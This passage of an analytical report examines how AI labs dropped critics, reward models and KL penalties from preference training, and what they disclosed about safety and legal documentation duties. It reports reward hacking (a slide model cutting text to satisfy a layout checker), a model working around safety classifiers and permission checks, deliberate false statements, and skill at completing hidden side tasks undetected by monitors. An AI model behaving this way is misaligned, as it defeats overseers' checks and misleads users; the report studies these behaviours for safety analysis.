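The student refuses 92% of the time when requests are split equally among the teachers, but it refuses only 70% of the time when a tenth of them go to the safety teacher. Sending dangerous requests to the safety teacher therefore matters as much as having one.

Adding a safety teacher to the merging stage takes few extra computing resources. For Solar Open 2, another copy of the model takes about 0.5 TB of ordinary memory and adds no computation per answer. A lab without a specialist safety model could use an earlier assistant whose refusals it has already tested, much as Zhipu reused its checkpoints. Most of the effort would go into collecting dangerous prompts, including ones that arise during agent tasks, and making sure they reach this teacher.

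### When the student cannot follow the teacher

A teacher that scores higher on benchmarks does not always produce a better student. Hong, Motwani and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with each of two teachers. The student improved a lot with a teacher of the same size, made by applying reinforcement learning to a closely related model, and very little with a 7-billion-parameter teacher that had higher benchmark scores. The pattern repeated with a 7-billion-parameter student and a 14-billion-parameter teacher.

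The successful teachers made their largest corrections at the openings of sentences and at points where the model decides how to continue its reasoning. The larger teachers corrected more of the technical content, such as digits. The runs also differed in how well the corrections combined, which the researchers measured with

C = ‖ average update ‖² / average of ‖ update ‖²

C is 1 when two equal updates point in the same direction, 0.5 when they are at right angles, and 0 when they point in opposite directions and cancel. The student can therefore learn little even when it disagrees strongly with the teacher.

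Distillation can also make a student worse. An update that brings the student closer to the teacher at one point may lead it into reasoning it cannot complete. The teacher's corrections are then less reliable because the text is already incoherent. The distillation loss can fall even as the student gets worse. In tests with Qwen and Llama models on the AIME, distillation raised the share of problems solved within 32 attempts when the student had first trained enough on the teacher's own answers.

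These results support the way labs now build their teachers. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), all the specialists start from the student's checkpoint and share its architecture. The paper measures how many of the most likely next tokens the teacher and student share, and notes that a student learns less easily from a teacher when this overlap is low. A specialist that has drifted far from the shared checkpoint may therefore be a worse teacher, so labs have a reason to limit drift even if they care only about performance.

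### Narrow prompts and less varied answers

Hong, Motwani and colleagues also warn that matching a teacher on narrow tasks may transfer only the abilities those tasks exercise. For example, a student may never learn to refuse as well as its teacher if no training prompt calls for a refusal.

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, found a different loss. They studied a variant in which one model is both student and teacher, and the teacher sees a correct answer before scoring the student's attempt. It tends to favour attempts that resemble the answer it has seen. If the model starts out k times as likely to write one correct solution as another, the ratio at the optimum becomes

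k · exp( (i₁ − i₂) / (1 + β) )

where i₁ and i₂ measure how much seeing the correct answers raises the teacher's probability for each solution, and β is the strength of a KL penalty against the original model. With k = 1.5, i₁ − i₂ = 1 and no penalty, a 60–40 split between two equally good solutions becomes 80–20. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would keep the ratio at 1.5 in theory, because both solutions earn the same reward.

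The experiments supported this. A 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to find paths through graphs in which several routes were correct but some were shorter. The self-distilled version did well on its first attempt, but further attempts rarely solved new problems. It failed completely on harder graphs that required routes it had neglected. In a simpler simulation with two equally rewarded groups of actions, GRPO kept both groups at every positive β tested, while self-distillation settled on one group whatever the penalty.

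Merging specialists does not have this particular bias, because the teachers see no correct answer. A student that matched its teacher exactly would be just as varied, though the teacher may have lost variety during its own reinforcement learning. Upstage reports that Solar Open 2's outputs became less varied during merging but did not collapse.

These averages understate the risk of losing rare behaviour. If a teacher asks the user for confirmation in 5% of cases, a student that never asks has a KL divergence of only 0.05 from it, while one that always asks has a divergence of 3.0. Imperfect training could easily leave the smaller error in place. To preserve this kind of occasional caution, a lab would need to include many prompts on which the teacher reliably shows it, and then count how often the student does.

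## What labs said about cost and about safety

Labs that removed parts of preference training rarely said how much they saved, and they said even less about safety. The table compares seven releases. "Not mentioned" means the developers did not discuss an effect on safety, not that they denied one. Zhipu's *GLM-5* and DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, do not claim that the changes left refusals or honesty intact.

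| Release | Part removed | Main reasons given | Saving reported | Effect on safety | Safety compared with and without the part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | critic, and reward model in the final stage | less compute, better scores, simplicity | no figure | not mentioned | none reported |
| SimPO models (2024) | reference model | better scores, lower cost | about 20% of run time, 10% of memory | named as a gap in the research | TruthfulQA only |
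| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | critic; learned reward models for reasoning problems | memory, compute and difficult training; reward hacking and retraining cost | no figure | less reward hacking, from the second change | none reported |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | separate judge for open-ended requests | training on tasks that no verifier can check | no figure | possible overconfidence | none reported |
| GLM-5 (2026) | KL penalty in the reasoning stage; old policy versions in agent training | faster improvement; infeasible storage | no figure | not mentioned | none reported |
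| TMax (2026) | KL penalty | higher reward | no figure | not mentioned | none reported |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | reward models that output a single number | fewer human labels, more robust scoring | no figure | not mentioned | none reported |

The only measured saving in the table comes from SimPO, a research method. DeepSeek published the total cost of training R1 but no estimate of how much a critic would have added. It also did not say how many human labels self-judging saved for V4.

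Meta and DeepSeek tested the finished Llama 3 and R1 models for safety. Those tests show how each model behaves, but they cannot separate the effect of training without a critic from the effects of the data, the rewards and other changes.

The 2026 reports on open models contain less about safety. DeepSeek's evaluation chapters for V4 cover knowledge, mathematics, coding, long documents, search, Chinese writing and office work. They include human ratings of the visual formatting of office documents, but no test of whether V4 refuses dangerous requests. The main text of *GLM-5* has no such test either. It reports that GLM-5 scored 43.2 on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 23.5 for the previous model. Zhipu presents this as progress in coding, although the same skill could help an attacker.

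DeepSeek examined how saving resources could affect the training process. Its scheduler can interrupt a model halfway through an answer to free GPUs for more urgent work. Restarting those answers from the beginning would bias training towards short answers, which are more likely to finish before an interruption. DeepSeek therefore saves each token as the model generates it and resumes from the last one. *DeepSeek-V4* contains no comparable discussion of how self-judging might affect refusals.

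### How far cost explains the removals

Cost explains the loss of the critic best. It also helps explain why some teams brought critics back once agent rollouts became expensive.

Zhipu also said it dropped old policy versions in GLM-5's agent training because of cost. It knowingly accepted some bias in the updates, and found that training became more stable.

Saving memory is a poor explanation for dropping the reference model, because keeping it takes so little extra memory. DeepSeek apparently still uses one. Its description of compressing V4's weights to 4 bits mentions reference models as well as teachers.

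DeepSeek's distillation stage is even harder to explain as an attempt to save resources. The company built software to support what it calls an "effectively unbounded number of teachers", each with up to trillions of parameters, and chose the more resource-intensive version of the method.

The only cost DeepSeek mentioned for V4's reward models was human labour. Elsewhere in *DeepSeek-V4*, it cites computing cost as a reason for merging two models. Chatbots often use a small extra model for jobs such as deciding whether to search the web. V4 does these jobs itself, so the system doesn't have to process the conversation twice and engineers don't have to maintain a second model. DeepSeek doesn't cite computing cost as a reason for having V4 judge its own answers, which suggests that GPU costs were not its main motive there.

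### Better scores, stability, simplicity and verifiers

Developers usually cited better scores when they dropped the reference model or weakened its penalty. SimPO's developers, the TMax team and, in mathematics, DeepSeek all gave this reason. Zhipu's reason for GLM-5 was faster improvement, which concerns both performance and compute. However, developers chose which reasons to publish, and a higher benchmark score is a better argument for a new method than a small memory saving.

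Meta chose DPO over PPO partly for stability. More often, labs added to their training methods to keep them stable. Moonshot added a mask to Kimi K2.5's loss, Zhipu used a slower routine for selecting tokens in GLM-5, and DeepSeek used full teacher distributions despite the extra resources they required.

Simplicity also mattered to Meta, but it explains little about DeepSeek's recent work. DeepSeek says in the conclusion of *DeepSeek-V4* that it kept many already tested components to reduce risk, which made the architecture relatively complex. It plans to simplify later versions.

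DeepSeek could train R1 to reason without a learned reward model because verifiers could check the answers. Moonshot and DeepSeek then let the policy judge itself on tasks that no verifier can check, so that step needs a different explanation. In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot describes self-judging as a way of extending alignment "from static into open-ended domains". Its aim was to train on more kinds of task, which a separate judge could also have allowed.

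Verifiers also create safety work. Zhipu trained a specialist model to make presentation slides and used a program to measure the layout of each rendered page. The model learned to satisfy the measurements by cutting off text that was too long or manipulating the spacing. Zhipu then closed the loopholes in the rendering program. The share of pages with the correct proportions rose from 40% to 92% over the whole training process, and people preferred GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's in 67.5% of comparisons. Repairing the reward worked here because the developers could see the fault on the page, but a policy that misleads users may leave no such visible sign.

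### Whether richer labs kept more parts

Hardware clearly affected which methods small teams chose. Khaki and colleagues, for example, had to compress their models to run PPO at all. If money affected large companies' choices in the same way, the richest ones should have kept the most parts of the training method.

The published cases don't show that pattern. Meta used a critic and two reward models for Llama 2, then dropped the critic for Llama 3, although it had the compute to train a model almost six times as large. DeepSeek and Zhipu both train models with hundreds of billions of parameters, yet DeepSeek kept a KL penalty in V3.2 and Zhipu removed it from GLM-5's reasoning stage. ByteDance restored the critic because it produced better results.

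Seven releases are too few for a firm conclusion, especially since their developers had different goals. The comparison also leaves out the current models of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies best able to run extra models, because neither publishes enough about its training.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, runs to more than 200 pages. The two products are the same model with different safeguards. The card's section on the training process describes post-training in one sentence. It says the aim was an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. It doesn't name an algorithm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next version's card, found no meaningful differences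 in the training section.

According to other parts of the September card, paid workers choose between answers, so Anthropic collects human preferences. The card also covers reward hacking and lying in reinforcement learning environments, and whether the model mentions being graded. Anthropic therefore uses reinforcement learning with some kind of grader, but the training section does not describe it.

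OpenAI covers data and training in less than a page of its card for GPT-5.6. It writes that its reasoning models are "trained to reason through reinforcement learning", and the same sentence appears in the earlier card for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's published work on deliberative alignment describes a separate judge, but this wording does not show whether the newer models learned from one.

Outsiders cannot tell from these descriptions whether either company trains a critic, how strongly it penalises drift from an earlier model, or whether a policy judges its own answers. They also cannot tell whether a change in refusals between two versions came from the algorithm, the data or the written principles.

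DeepSeek and Zhipu publish their training losses in detail, but their latest reports contain few or no safety tests. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages of tests but not its training losses. Researchers need both kinds of information about the same model to link the removal of a model component to a change in safety. A lab could supply much of the missing information without publishing its full training method, by stating whether it used a fixed reference model, how far the policy moved from it, and which scorers stayed separate from the policy.

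### What the law requires labs to document

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the training methods, the key design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the model is designed to optimise. Developers must also record the computing power, training time and energy they used. Training without a critic or a KL penalty would plausibly count as a key design choice, so a lab should have a written record of its reason.

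The Act requires more documentation when a model may pose systemic risk, which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then describe how it evaluated the model, any adversarial testing, and adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning. These rules could give regulators the combination of training details and safety tests that outside researchers lack. But the Act does not require developers to run experiments with and without each part of the training, and a stated reason can be as short as "to accelerate RL improvement".

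Other readers receive much less. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to information about its architecture, licence, intended uses and data, but not the reasons for its training choices. The public is entitled to a summary of the training content. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI discloses that it obtained private text, image, video and audio datasets from third parties, but does not name them. The summary is about data, so a reader would not learn from it how OpenAI rewards its models.

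California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, relies more on publication. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. When they release such a model, they must publish basic information such as its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers must also send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. SB 53 does not require developers to name their training algorithm or explain why they removed part of it.

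Anthropic uses one compliance framework for SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements. The framework covers how the company assesses and reduces severe risks. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act gives the public a right to know why a lab chose a training method.

### What DeepSeek's V4 document contains

DeepSeek (2026) published an eight-page technical document for V4 in April. It covers the model's architecture, size, licence, uses and data. It describes post-training only in a short paragraph about question-and-answer pairs, which DeepSeek's researchers produce by hand or automatically. A small portion of the pairs may come from user input, which DeepSeek says it encrypts and anonymises.

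The document does not mention GRPO, reward models, distillation or safety tests. DeepSeek describes the first three at length in its research report, so outsiders can learn far more about alignment training from that voluntary report than from this formal document.

DeepSeek does not say which law the document is meant to satisfy, but its headings closely match the parts of the EU's standard documentation form intended for companies building on a model. If the document is meant to satisfy the EU's AI Act, DeepSeek left out its reasons deliberately, because the Act reserves them for regulators.

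DeepSeek might not have to give regulators those reasons either. The Act exempts models with open licences and public weights from both kinds of documentation, unless they pose systemic risk. The larger V4 model uses 49 billion parameters per token and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% below the EU's threshold and roughly a tenth of California's.

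The EU's total also includes training after pretraining. For V3.2, DeepSeek used more than 10% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining, and the same share for V4 would put its total above 10²⁵. This estimate is rough, and the EU can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds. But for a model this close to the threshold, a small amount of alignment compute could determine whether the developer has to document its alignment choices.

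### Whether safety work moved elsewhere

Labs can reply that the parts they removed were never very good safeguards, and that training on written principles, testing before release and monitoring afterwards might protect users better. OpenAI, for instance, writes that learning to reason helps its models follow its policies and resist attempts to bypass safety rules.

Some of Anthropic's results support this reply. Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. It refused malicious requests to use a computer or write code about as often as other recent Claude models. On an external benchmark, it was Anthropic's most robust model against instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic detected the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than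 0.01% of completions. It did so to complete the user's task, and Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions.

The model also did worse in some of the same tests. When a conversation consisted of a single harmful request, it gave undesirable answers somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It was also more likely to deliberately state something false when a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) called for it and the model rated the harm as low. On Anthropic's website, safety instructions in the system prompt improved its answers to harmful requests, so a safeguard outside the model can make up for some weaknesses in its training, at least in products that include those instructions.

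Testing found these changes after they had happened, whereas a KL penalty acts during training. The two are complementary, so a good test result does not make the penalty redundant. The setbacks also do not show that a penalty would have helped, because Anthropic does not say in the training section whether it used one.

The evidence for written principles is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 endorsed its constitution slightly more than Mythos 5 did, but a model can learn to approve of a text without following it under pressure. Behavioural tests are better evidence, though they cannot show how much of a result came from the constitution.

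Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It also raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

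People still have to interpret test results. Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic decides whether a new model has crossed a risk threshold: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good, and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low for version 5.2. But outsiders can't easily tell how much protection the tests provide without a result fixed in advance that would stop a release.

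The reply is weakest for models that anyone can download. A company can monitor requests and run classifiers on its own servers, but not on other people's. DeepSeek applies its terms of service to use of V4 through its own interface, while the downloadable weights carry only the permissive MIT licence. Unless users add safeguards, the safety of downloaded copies depends mainly on what V4 learned in training.
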